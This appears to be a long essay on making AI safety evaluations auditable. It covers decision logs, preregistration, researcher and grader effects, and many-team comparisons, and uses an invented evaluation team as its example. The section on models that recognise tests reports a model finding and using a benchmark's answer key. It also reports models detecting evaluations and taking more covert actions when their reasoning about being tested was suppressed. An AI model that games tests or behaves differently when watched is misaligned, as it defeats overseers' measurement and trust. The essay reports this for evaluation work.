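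The audit trail also includes the data and everything the researcher made from it. Lincoln and Guba took its six categories from a 1983 dissertation by Edward Halpern. Most have an obvious counterpart in a test of an AI model:

| Category of record | Interview study | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Recordings and field notes | The model's full replies and actions |
| Reduced and analysed data | Summaries and early ideas | Scores for each task, graders' comments |
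| Reconstructed and synthesised data | Themes, interpretations, the final report | The overall result, drafts of the report |
| Process notes | Decisions of method and the reasons for them | Changes to tasks, prompts or grading, and the reasons for them |
| Intentions and dispositions | The proposal, personal notes, expectations | The plan, the threat the team had in mind, forecasts |
| Development of instruments | Pilot interviews, draft questions | Trial tasks, discarded prompts, checks on the grader |

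Lincoln and Guba borrowed the idea of checking these records from financial auditing, in which an accountant examines how a company keeps its books and whether the final figures follow from them. In an inquiry audit, an outsider does the same for a piece of research. According to UConn's summary of the book, the auditor examines the study's process, using records such as the investigator's daily journal, and then checks that the data support the findings and recommendations. The first check is for what Lincoln and Guba call dependability, and the second is for confirmability. To check confirmability, the auditor can trace several findings back to the interview notes.

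An inquiry audit of an AI evaluation would therefore examine the evaluators' work. The auditor would check whether the records of Petrie's team support a score of five out of 20, not whether her model can break into a network.

In this kind of audit, the auditor can't examine what nobody wrote down, and some of what researchers know is what Guba calls tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. For example, an experienced hacker might sense that a model is close to succeeding and keep prompting it, and the trail would contain the extra prompts but not the hunch. Guba thinks competent investigators put such knowledge into words as quickly as they can. An auditor who checks only whether the conclusions follow from the records will also miss a badly chosen question, such as when a team keeps flawless records of a test for the wrong threat.

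### Whether journals improve research

There is little evidence that journals improve research, and much of it comes from researchers describing their own experience. Nadin and Cassell (2006), in *The use of a research diary as a tool for reflexive practice*, report that a diary prompted insights that informed several decisions about method and theory. They recommend diaries to all researchers, whatever their philosophy of knowledge. *Exploring Barriers and Facilitators to Patients and Members of the Public Contributing*, a study of how the public takes part in rapid assessments of health technology, gives a more specific example. One researcher kept a diary organised by Olmos-Vega's four kinds of reflexivity and restructured the interview guide as a result, though nobody knows what the old guide would have found.

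*Encouraging Reflective Practices in Doctoral Students through Research Journals* (Orange, 2016) compares two classes of eight doctoral students who kept journals during their first qualitative project. Orange had found that many earlier students treated the journal as an afterthought, and some seemed to have written the whole thing in one evening. Both classes saw sample journals, but only one received weekly prompts, such as a question about how the students' biases might be affecting their analysis. In the prompted class's journals, Orange counted 12 passages about the student's own role as a researcher, compared with five in the other class, and 11 passages of reflection on data analysis, compared with four.

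Orange taught both classes, wrote the prompts and coded the journals, and acknowledges that the prompted students might have written more reflective journals anyway. The study also measured the journals and not the research, so it does not show whether students who write more about their biases reach better conclusions. *Using reflexivity journaling to lessen the emic etic divide*, a study of Ethiopian immigrant women, repeats a warning from earlier literature that attention to reflexivity does not guarantee rigour.

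A journal could be worth keeping for safety evaluations even if it never made anyone think more clearly, as long as other people read it and use it to check the work.

### What readers learn when researchers report a journal

Published papers often mention a journal without describing what was in it. For *An explanatory sequential mixed method study of nursing students' self-efficacy*, Abudu-Birresborn, Puts and colleagues (2025) surveyed student nurses in Ghana and interviewed 17 of them. They discuss whether their survey data met the assumptions of a regression in several paragraphs, with plots. They cover the journal in two sentences, explaining that the lead researcher kept it "to enhance credibility" and to stay conscious of assumptions and prejudices. This gives readers enough detail to judge the regression but not the journal.

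For *Reflecting the voices of prison officers* (Forsyth, Shaw and Shepherd, 2025), Forsyth conducted 27 interviews and used a journal to record decisions, emotional responses and changes of perspective. The team discloses that it already believed in the value of support, supervision and training for prison officers, and it concluded that officers need better support. The journal might show whether the belief influenced the conclusion, but the section on reflexivity doesn't quote an entry or describe an interpretation that Forsyth reconsidered. *I Am Not Lonely; I Am Just No Longer Needed* (2026), a study of older men in Lisbon, reports that journals and an audit trail documented tensions between the participants' interpretations and the researcher's. Its summary of these records doesn't describe any particular disagreement.

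Readers can infer from sentences like these that the researchers knew about the practice and that a record probably exists, which someone could ask to see. The sentences don't show how often anyone wrote in it, whether it changed a decision, or whether it supports the findings. Word limits may explain some of the brevity, and participants' privacy is a good reason not to publish whole journals, but one dated example would take up little space.

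Some researchers do show part of the record. *The experience of living with vitiligo in Nigeria* includes diary excerpts in its results and reports an audit of the data and analysis, but the paragraph on the audit doesn't name the auditor or mention any problems.

Munyangi wa Nkola, Akilimali Zalagile and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and Acceptability of Artemisia annua Herbal Tea for Malaria Treatment*, had a strong reason to be open, because one of the investigators used to be affiliated with associations that document the plant they were studying. During fieldwork in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one investigator wrote a journal entry at the end of each day, recording the date, the event that prompted the entry, the associated emotion, and any new or revised category of analysis. A four-page excerpt is in an annex. The team also fixed its main categories before the fieldwork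 and logged each later addition with the date, the passage that suggested it, and the reason for keeping or rejecting it.

This much detail lets readers notice problems they would miss if the paper had stated only that the team kept a journal. Munyangi wa Nkola and colleagues write that the journal covered 11 weeks of fieldwork, but the dates they give, 1 September to 1 November 2025, span less than nine. This may be an error, or the team may have counted preparation time. An auditor with the full journal could quickly find out which.

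### World Wide Dishes

In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) used the records of their own AI dataset project, World Wide Dishes, to study how the collection had worked. In April 2024, volunteers contributed text and images about 765 dishes, many of them from African countries. The team reached these volunteers through people from each region, whom they called community ambassadors.

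The organisers had two kinds of record. Between November 2023 and April 2024, they kept shared working documents, including a running file where they discussed feedback from contributors. Between August and October 2024, nine organisers looked back on the project. Four sent voice messages to Dalal, who asked follow-up questions, and five wrote in a shared document. Dalal had joined after the project and had experience of ethnographic research. Hall and Dalal coded three of the nine accounts, drew up provisional themes, and agreed on a coding scheme with their co-authors before coding the rest.

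The resulting paper explains decisions that a datasheet would probably omit. For example, the organisers first showed contributors the full consent form their university had approved. Ambassadors objected that people could open and translate the form but not understand it, so the organisers wrote a short version that linked to the full one. Ambassadors also noticed contributors uploading pictures from the internet without a suitable licence, and the team started holding regular sessions on the rules.

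The later accounts are weaker evidence. Hall and colleagues concluded that the ambassadors' work had been essential, but all nine organisers who wrote or recorded accounts had been ambassadors themselves. In July, before it collected the accounts, the team had already decided to write a paper about the ambassadors' role. One of Dalal's prompts asked why contributors had engaged with the organiser. A question like this can add useful detail about a theme but is unlikely to show that the theme is wrong. Hall and colleagues openly describe their material as reconstruction and regard its subjectivity as an asset.

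That choice is defensible for a study of what the work was like. It would be less suitable for a safety evaluation, where a central question is often what the evaluators expected before they knew the score. Once people know that a model completed five of 20 tasks, they can't reliably remember whether they had expected two or ten.

### A decision log for evaluations

An evaluation decision log would adapt the methodological part of Lincoln and Guba's journal. The International Network's guide already calls for a record of changes, and the log would add what the evaluators expected, what they would have reported without the change, and who disagreed.

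Each evaluator should write down a forecast before the first run, without seeing anyone else's. After that, the team adds an entry whenever it makes a decision that could change a number or conclusion in the report, such as dropping a faulty task, giving the model a new tool, or accepting an answer that the grader first marked wrong. The decision to stop testing also needs an entry, and it is easy to overlook because nothing in the test changes.

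Here is an entry that Petrie's team might have written. The people in it are invented.

| Field | Entry 14 |
|---|---|
| Date and writer | 12 May, 4.40 pm, Joan Petrie |
| Expected result | On 4 May, before the first run, Petrie expected the model to complete four of the 20 tasks, and Daniel Osei expected eight. It has completed five. |
| Change | Osei, who has no ties to the developer, will spend as long again on each of the 15 tasks that Petrie recorded as failures. |
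| Reason | Petrie stopped early on six tasks because the model's attempts looked hopeless. She used to work with the people who built its safeguards and may have trusted them too much. |
| Objection | Ruth Lindqvist points out that last year's model did not get this extra time, so the two scores will no longer be comparable. |
| Otherwise | The team would have reported five out of 20. |
| Added 19 May | The model completed two more tasks. The team will report both totals and use five for the comparison with last year's model. |

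The entry includes two things that Petrie's positionality statement left out. The model had already beaten her forecast when she stopped, so she had little reason to suspect that the score was too low, but Osei's forecast would have given her one. Lindqvist's objection also explains why the report needs both totals. Without it, a later reader might have compared seven with last year's score.

The "otherwise" field is the hardest to fill in, but evaluators can often calculate the answer. If they change the grading rule, they can apply the old rule to the same replies. If they remove two faulty tasks that the model failed, its score rises from 5 out of 20 (25%) to 5 out of 18 (28%), and they can report both. If they improve the prompts, they can keep the earlier score. Sometimes they can only guess, for example when they abandon a whole line of testing, and they should label the entry as a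 guess.

### Preregistration and run records

Evaluators who already publish their plans and save their data might reasonably ask why they also need a log. Researchers preregister a study by depositing a dated plan, usually in a public registry, before they collect data, so that they can't quietly change the research question to fit the results. Wilson and colleagues count both diaries and preregistration among strategies for reflexivity, and Wilson preregistered the quantitative studies.

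Preregistration prevents some kinds of bias better than a log does. If Petrie's team has publicly defined success as gaining control of a particular server, readers will notice if it later counts getting halfway as success. A log with the same definition is less convincing if the team could have edited it. The *Artemisia* study has the same weakness. Munyangi wa Nkola and colleagues describe fixing their categories in advance as pre-registration, but they mention only writing the categories down, not depositing them with anyone.

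However, no plan can include prompts that evaluators invent in response to what the model does. Guba distinguishes designs that researchers fix in advance from designs that unfold during the study and end only when researchers reach a practical limit, such as time or money. Much elicitation unfolds in this second way. Guba advises researchers to specify whatever they can in advance and stay flexible about the rest. An evaluation team could preregister the tasks, the definition of success, the minimum effort on each task and the forecasts, and use the log to record everything it decides later.

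If publishing the plan would reveal the test to the developer or to attackers, the team can instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code computed from the file. Practically any change to the file produces a different code, so when the team eventually releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the plan is the original. The team could also publish a hash of the log at the end of each day.

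Automatic run records have the opposite strengths to a written log. Evaluation software can save every prompt, reply, setting and score, unedited and with the exact time. This captures choices that nobody noticed making, such as leaving a setting at its default, which a written log will miss. But run records do not contain the reason for a change, the objection to it, or the test that the team discussed and never ran. They can also be very long. Fifty attempts at each of 20 tasks produce 1,000 transcripts, and a reviewer who opened them all might still not learn why the team stopped at 50 attempts per task.

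A reviewer can check these records against one another. If the run records show a new prompt for the grading model on 9 May but the log has no entry for that change, the reviewer can ask why. A mismatch is more serious if the log describes an afternoon of determined prompting but the run records contain only three attempts.

### Obstacles and possible answers

The developer may regard details of the model as confidential, but many log entries don't need them. For example, "We raised the number of attempts from ten to 50" reveals nothing about how a model works. When an entry does need a confidential detail, evaluators can put it in a separate file and refer to it by a label, so that the developer's right to redact covers only the detail. This won't help if the decision itself is revealing, such as a choice to test an unannounced feature. In that case, the published log can still include the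 entry's number and date, with a note that the developer withheld the rest.

Security-sensitive findings need stricter handling, because attackers could use an entry that explains which prompt got past a safeguard. The log can give the run number and leave the prompt in a restricted record. Even saying that a certain approach worked may be dangerous until the developer has fixed the weakness, so some entries will have to wait. Evaluators could set a date for reconsidering each of these, since the delay could otherwise easily become permanent.

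Litigation is harder to deal with. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, and writing "private" on a diary does not protect it. An entry such as "Lindqvist thinks we are releasing this too early" could be damaging in court, so a company's lawyers may advise staff to write less. Evaluators can reduce the risk by recording decisions and reasons without speculating about colleagues' motives. They can also set a retention period before any dispute arises, because they can't safely delete relevant records once they expect a lawsuit. A log might also help the company by showing that it took an objection seriously and acted on it. Evaluators will probably still be less candid, particularly inside developers, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a record of decisions. If a company forbids staff to record objections at all, however, its log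 is far less useful, and its report should disclose the rule.

Deadlines can also make a decision log hard to keep up. *The Role of Emotional Granularity in Critical Reflexivity* (2026), a study that used reflexive diaries, notes that it is harder to keep people following a more complex diary protocol. A decision log should therefore have few fields and short entries. Software could fill in the time, the run numbers and the altered setting, leaving people to write the reason and the objection. At five minutes each, 30 entries would take two and a half hours, which is manageable in an evaluation that lasts weeks. If the team falls behind, it should mark late entries as late instead of giving them the date of the decision.

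Some people will write entries for show. Orange's students needed a journal to get full marks, and some produced the minimum. Prompts can lead to longer entries, but people can answer a prompt about bias insincerely to look thoughtful, so the log mainly records things that others can check: a forecast, a change, the name of an objector, a score under the old rule. The labelling company Emérita used its project records to rate individual staff. Managers shouldn't use the log this way, because staff would then have a reason to hide their doubts. If the log of a difficult evaluation records no objections, a reviewer should be suspicious, although the team may simply have agreed.

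### What to publish and what to keep private

Evaluators need to decide who will read the records before they start writing them. Salmons, in *Reflexivity in Practice*, advises researchers to settle whether the process and its products are public or private, and keeps some of both. For an evaluation, three levels of access seem sensible:

| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The forecasts, each decision that altered a reported result, the reason for it, the result without it, and the number of entries withheld |
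| An outside reviewer | The complete decision log, the run records, drafts of the report, and the names of people who objected |
| The writer alone | The personal diary, unless a court demands it |

The public version can leave out names. Readers need to know that someone on the team thought the comparison with last year's model was unfair, but not that it was Lindqvist. Colleagues may still guess who objected, so the team should ask her before publishing it.

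Keeping the diary private encourages people to write honestly, but it also means they can hide the real reason for a decision there. If Petrie writes in her diary that she gave up on a task because she was exhausted, but writes "no further progress likely" as the reason in the log, the log is wrong. Whatever influenced a decision belongs in the log, even if it is embarrassing. The rest can stay in the diary, such as her feelings about former colleagues on days when those feelings didn't affect the work.

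The outside reviewer would do something close to Lincoln and Guba's inquiry audit. The reviewer could trace each of the report's main claims back to the model's replies, then check several randomly chosen days of run records to see whether the log accounts for what happened. A short published statement could name the reviewer and say who paid for the review, what the reviewer read and which claims the records failed to support. The reviewer would also be the best person to choose any sample entries for publication, because when researchers choose the excerpt themselves, even one as open as the four pages in the *Artemisia* study leaves readers wondering about the other pages.

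## Measuring how evaluators affect their results

A decision log records what Petrie's team did and why, but to learn what a different team would have found, someone has to repeat the work. A researcher effect is a difference in results caused by who did the study and how they behaved, rather than by what they studied. Survey researchers, social scientists and medical researchers have tried to measure such effects. Some of their methods would suit AI evaluations, but their findings cast doubt on whether a short biography of the evaluator can tell readers how to correct a score.

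### Interviewers and observers

People give different answers to different interviewers. Finkel, Guterbock and Borg (1991) measured this in a poll before Virginia's 1989 election for governor, in which one candidate, Douglas Wilder, was Black. White voters were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to tell a Black interviewer than a white one that they supported Wilder. Wilder won by less than one point, so a pollster's choice of interviewers could easily have changed the forecast.

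Finkel and colleagues could measure the effect because many interviewers had asked similar people the same questions. Qualitative researchers often have only one interviewer, so they instead describe who asked the questions, what participants knew about that person, and how the answers might have differed with someone else. The wheelchair user who interviewed disabled people about AI assistants believed that they spoke more frankly to her. She may well have been right, but measuring the difference would have required a second interviewer.

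People also behave differently when someone is watching. Hospital staff, for example, clean their hands more often when they can see an inspector. Researchers who observe people at work often stay for weeks, hoping that everyone will get used to them, and describe any signs that people didn't.

### Many teams, one dataset

Analysts can also reach different results from data that someone else has collected. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 professional footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means that skin tone made no difference. The median of 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically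 significant effect in this direction, and nine did not.

The teams disagreed less than the full range suggests. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates were between 1.02 and 1.48, and the two highest had very wide margins of error. But anyone who hired only one of these teams would have had a nearly one-in-three chance of being told there was no significant effect.

The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of factors such as a player's position or height. The choice by some teams to adjust for a player's club or league caused a long argument. A preliminary reanalysis suggested that this adjustment might explain why some of those teams found nothing significant. However, the data gave only each player's current club, while the red cards came from whole careers. The organisers asked the ten teams concerned to rerun their analyses without club or league, then let them decide which version to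 submit.

Neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of their methods readily explained the differences. The correlation between team leaders' initial beliefs and their results was only 0.14, although with so few teams the true figure could have been anywhere from −0.25 to 0.49. By the time they submitted their final analyses, the correlation had risen to 0.43. The analysts had probably adjusted their beliefs to fit what they found, which is another reason for evaluators to record their forecasts before a test.

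Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to explain such differences by cataloguing each team's decisions. They gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every researcher who finished would be a co-author whatever the result, so nobody needed a striking finding to get published. The 71 teams with numerical results produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter of these significantly supported the hypothesis, 17% significantly contradicted it, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero.

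Breznau and colleagues then tested how far 107 of the teams' decisions, together with the researchers' expertise and beliefs, could explain these differences:

| What differed | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|
| All the estimates | 95.2% |
| Estimates between one team and another | 82.4% |
| Teams' overall conclusions | 80.1% |

The researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2% of the variation in all the estimates. Teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

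Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the headline figure of 95.2% combines differences between teams with differences among the estimates of a single team. Most teams ran at least a dozen analyses on subjects ranging from housing to unemployment, and there is no reason to expect immigration to affect support for all of these equally. Engzell adds that most of the estimates were close to zero, as in the earlier study whose data the teams used, so the exercise could count as a successful replication. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis.

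For evaluator effects, Engzell's distinction matters more than the headline result. The relevant quantity is the difference between teams, and part of that difference comes from a vague question. "Can this model help with a cyberattack?" is similarly vague. Two teams could choose different kinds of attack and get very different scores without either making a mistake. They could remove that part of the difference by agreeing on the tasks, and a study of evaluators should separate it from differences in skill or judgment. *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* also argues that some many-analyst studies have given too pessimistic a picture because they did not properly identify where the variation came from.

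The organisers of these studies may also have chosen unusually difficult questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* largely avoids this problem by taking a random sample of 100 published studies, stratified to cover different kinds of research. At least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each study. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% reached the opposite conclusion. Effect sizes were much less stable, with only 34% of the reanalyses coming within a narrow margin (0.05 standard deviations) of the original figure. Again, analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results.

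The type of study made more difference. For experiments, 44% of reanalyses came within the narrow margin, compared with 28% for observational studies. AI evaluations are mostly experiments, which is encouraging. However, these analysts all started with finished data. AI evaluators also produce the data, by writing prompts and deciding when to stop, so they have more opportunities to influence the result.

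Knowing the analysts' qualifications and opinions would therefore have given readers little idea which way the estimates leaned. Most of these analysts were trained academics, so the studies did not compare experts with novices and do not show that expertise is irrelevant to AI evaluations.

AI agents can now also do this kind of analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that they can be at least as varied in their methods as human researchers, and that their bias arose when they interpreted the results, not when they estimated the numbers. An evaluator who delegates the analysis to agents should therefore check how the agents reached their verdict as well as their calculations.

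### Whether prior views predict results

Breznau later reached a different conclusion from the same experiment. Before seeing any data, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) classed 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, size and experience, they found that pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects of immigration on support for social policies. The gap was 0.085 on the study's standardised scale, equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd.

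They traced 68% of this gap to five choices of method, including whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving, and whether to include every available country. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive.

Borjas and Breznau explain that the original study missed the effect because it adjusted for the teams' choices of method, and they think opinions influence results through those choices. Suppose Petrie's loyalty to her former colleagues makes her stop testing early. If someone compares her only with evaluators who stopped equally early, her loyalty will seem to make no difference.

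In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reanalysed the data and argue that the result depends on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's coding of the teams' disciplines effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the theory. Once Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny any coding error and stand by their conclusions in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*.

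Both sides ran many versions of the analysis and got very different results. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a fairly lenient threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84, and according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the effect was significant only in the original version and two close variants. Running many checks is not very reassuring if the same people choose which checks to run.

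The case for an effect looks weak. Before adjustment, the average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by only 0.033, and the larger gap appeared only after the adjustment for discipline. Nine anti-immigration teams are also too few to settle the question, as Borjas and Breznau accept. It would be just as hard to show that evaluators who fear AI report models to be more dangerous than other evaluators do, because dozens of teams would have to record their views and then test the same model.

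### Who paid for the study

Medical researchers have had more success measuring the effect of funding. A 2012 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 48 studies. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* explains that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as other research to report a positive outcome. If half of independently funded trials favoured the treatment, about two-thirds of industry-funded trials would. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, its results were the same as, or similar to, those of earlier reviews.

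The 2012 review found no difference between industry-funded and other trials on standard measures of quality, such as the risk of bias. However, industry-funded researchers may have drawn conclusions that their data did not justify, which a reader who checked only the methods would have missed. AI developers could likewise run a sound test and then describe the result too favourably, so an outside reviewer should compare the report's conclusions with its scores.

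These comparisons do not prove that the money changed anyone's judgment. Companies may pay for trials of the drugs they expect to work. They may also compare a new drug with a weak alternative, which would be a real bias, but it would arise before the trial starts.

More recent figures suggest that the degree of industry involvement matters. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The most cited trials are not typical, since successful treatments attract attention.

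Medical researchers can make these comparisons because most clinical trial reports declare who paid for the trial. Most of the AI audit reports that Staufer and colleagues surveyed disclosed nothing about evaluators' pay or conflicts of interest, so AI researchers mostly can't do the same. Several hundred funding disclosures would let researchers measure whether developers' own tests produce more reassuring results than outsiders' tests of similar models, though a single disclosure may not help readers interpret the report it appears in.

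### What changes the score of an AI model

Evaluators can change a score by how much effort they put into elicitation. Suppose that a model has a chance p of completing a task on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that the evaluator records a success if any attempt works. With k attempts, the chance of recording a success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt and the attempts are independent, an evaluator who allows ten attempts has a 40% chance of recording at least one success. With 50 attempts the chance is 92%, though the model is the same. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, because a model that misinterprets a task once will probably misinterpret it again, so the true increase is usually smaller. A team can show the increase by reporting its score after one, ten and 50 attempts. Readers could then see whether the score was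 still rising when the team stopped.

The wording of a prompt also affects results, much as the interviewer does in a poll. The UK AI Security Institute tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question. Two evaluators who phrase prompts differently could therefore disagree considerably about the same model, and they could check for this by exchanging prompts.

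Graders' backgrounds can also affect results. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research by Pei and Jurgens showing that demographic characteristics influence which texts people consider offensive. The effect on other safety ratings could be larger or smaller. A grader's training probably matters more than their age or gender when they judge whether instructions would produce a working explosive, because that depends on chemistry, while the offensiveness of a joke depends partly on who hears it.

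Evaluators can measure how the choice of grader affects their results by giving the same replies to different kinds of graders. If chemists mark 30 of 200 replies as dangerous and graders without chemistry training mark 50, the choice of grader moves the result from 15% to 25%. The report should give both figures and explain which group is more likely to be right. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could not fully reproduce many human evaluations because the original papers omitted essential details about the annotators, instructions and procedures. Without these details, nobody can repeat an evaluation closely enough to measure the effect of changing the graders.

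An evaluator's training may also affect what gets tested. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate datasets for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they treated red teaming as exploration or as classification. An explorer might spend a day on one long conversation, while a classifier might sort replies to a fixed list of prompts into safe and unsafe. The study also found that risks arise from conversations with several turns and in several languages, as well as from single prompts. It did not measure how many dangerous replies each approach would find. A follow-up study could do so by giving both kinds of practitioner the same model and the same amount of time.

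Government institutes are well placed to run such comparisons because they already test some models jointly. A joint exercise is most informative if each institute first works alone and records its own score. If they agree on every prompt and grading rule beforehand, their scores may match closely without showing what each would have found alone.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models react to being tested, much as people react to being watched. In March 2026 Anthropic described how its model Claude Opus 4.6 found and used the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of how well models find answers on the web. The questions were so oddly specific that the model guessed it was being tested and worked out which test it was taking. An ordinary user's question has no answer key, so the model's score on the questions where it used the key overstated how well it would do in real use.

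A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect several recent measurements:

| Evidence of recognition | Where | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representations | Software engineering problems (SWE-bench Verified) | About 26% of problems |
| Internal representations | A test of destructive coding | About 16% |
| Internal representations | Real conversations that users had agreed to share | Under 1% |
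| Statements by Claude Opus 4.7 | One alignment evaluation | Roughly 9% of transcripts |

Anthropic developed the technique behind the figures for internal representations. These figures show that models often register something test-like, but not that this changes their behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research came closer to showing that it does. Their model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning.

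That experiment resembles a study where hospital staff only sometimes know about the inspector. The experiment shows that awareness of a test can change a safety score, but it does not measure the rate in real use, which differs from a test in many other ways.

Running the same test more often won't solve the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One shows a certain behaviour in every test-like setting and never in ordinary use, and the other shows it half the time in both. Both models score 50% when results are averaged over an equal mixture of the two settings. An evaluator can tell the models apart only by measuring each setting separately.

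Vishwarupe and colleagues propose repeating a sample of the tasks in settings that resemble real use. Independent raters first try to tell the test settings from the realistic ones, although a model may detect differences that people miss. The evaluators then remove possible clues, such as a typical benchmark format, one at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. They must use the same grading rule throughout, or a difference between graders could be mistaken for a difference in the model. If they cannot build a convincing realistic version of a task, they should say that its result may not apply outside the test.

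The direction of the error depends on the test. Recognizing the test made the model look more capable than it was in the BrowseComp incident, but would probably make a model look safer in a test for deception. Evaluators should therefore report any signs that the model recognized the test beside each result instead of giving one general warning.

### Separating the evaluator from the model

A simple statistical model brings these influences together:

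score = model + evaluator + interaction + error

"Model" is how well the model does on average across all evaluators, and "evaluator" is how far one evaluator's scores tend to be above or below the others'. "Interaction" covers evaluators who get unusually good or bad results with one model, perhaps because they have used that company's models for years. "Error" is chance, including which tasks they happened to use. Test recognition has no term of its own, so if it affects every evaluator equally, it is included in the "model" term and nobody will notice it.

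Researchers can summarise the evaluators' influence as a share of the variance, the usual measure of how spread out a set of numbers is:

evaluator's share = evaluator variance ÷ (model variance + evaluator variance + interaction variance + error variance)

Take an invented case in which teams in Oslo, Nairobi and Toronto test one model. Each draws 100 tasks at random from the same large pool, then does its own prompting and grading. Oslo reports a score of 42%, Nairobi 50% and Toronto 61%. Some of this difference is luck, and the teams can estimate how much:

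| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | (42 + 50 + 61) ÷ 3 | 51% |
| Variance between teams | (9² + 1² + 10²) ÷ 2 | 91 squared points |
| Variance from chance | 51 × 49 ÷ 100 | About 25 squared points |
| Variance from the teams | 91 − 25 | About 66 squared points |
| Typical size of the team effect | √66 | About 8 points |
| Teams' share of the variance | 66 ÷ 91 | About 73% |

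The second row shows the variance between teams, which is the sum of each team's squared distance from the average, divided by one less than the number of teams. The third row shows the variance we would expect if the teams had worked in exactly the same way and differed only by chance.

Readers should therefore have less confidence in a single score. If only the Nairobi team had tested the model, it would probably have reported 50% with a margin of about 10 points either way, which allows for chance but not for the choice of team. With a typical team effect of 8 points, the margin should be about 19.

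Adding tasks would hardly reduce the margin. If Nairobi used 400 tasks, the variance from chance would fall from 25 to about 6, but the variance from the teams would still be 66, so the margin would only shrink to about 17 points. The average of three teams with 100 tasks each has a margin of about 11 points. A funder who wants an accurate figure should therefore pay for more teams before paying for more tasks, at least when team effects are this large.

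The figure of 8 points is very uncertain. If the teams did not differ, chance would produce a spread this wide about once in 40 exercises. A standard 95% interval for the team effect runs from zero to about 60 points, which is too wide to be much use. With ten teams and the same variance, the interval would run from about 4 to 17 points. An exercise with three teams can show that the teams differ, but it can't reliably measure by how much.

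The three teams also can't separate the effect of the evaluator from the interaction between evaluator and model, because they tested only one model. Suppose they also test last year's model and score it at 32%, 40% and 51%. Each team finds an improvement of 10 points, so readers can trust the improvement even though they don't know which level is right. If all three instead score the old model at 40%, the improvements are 2, 10 and 21 points. Toronto then seems particularly skilled with the new model, and a claim about progress depends heavily on who did the testing.

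To find out why their results differ, the teams can grade each other's transcripts. If Oslo applies its grading rule to Toronto's transcripts and gets 58% instead of 61%, grading accounts for about 3 of the 19 points between them. The remaining 16 come from luck and from differences in prompting, tools and persistence. The teams can look for those differences in their decision logs, which might show that Oslo stopped after ten attempts and Toronto after 50.

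The teams should not explain the gap by comparing biographies. Toronto might have two former hackers, a bigger budget and a member who fears AI, and nobody could tell from three scores which of these made the difference. Random assignment would give a better answer. An organisation with 20 evaluators could tell only a randomly chosen half of them which company had made the model, then compare the two groups' scores. It could test the effect of time or money in the same way.

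### When measurement can replace self-description

If several teams can test the same model with agreed tasks, readers learn more from the teams' scores than from statements about their backgrounds. If four other teams got nearly the same result as Petrie, readers don't need to guess whether Petrie's loyalty lowered the score. Evaluators should still disclose financial ties, partly because nobody can study the effect of funding without that information. But they could reasonably leave out most other personal details and spend the effort on repeating the tests.

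Many important evaluations have only one evaluator, but a small team can still measure part of its own influence on the results. Two members can test the same random sample of tasks separately, or a second grader can mark some of the replies without seeing the first grader's marks. The team can also analyse its data in several ways, as METR did in its November assessment of Anthropic. The resulting range of results doesn't show what a different organisation would have found, since METR chose the alternative analyses itself.

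Access may also be impossible to repeat. A team that arrived at Anthropic after METR's assessment would find different models, and staff who had already answered the same questions. Another team could reanalyse the records if Anthropic allowed it, but could not repeat the original interviews. In such cases, readers have to rely more on dated forecasts, a log of decisions and an account of the evaluators' relationships with the staff.

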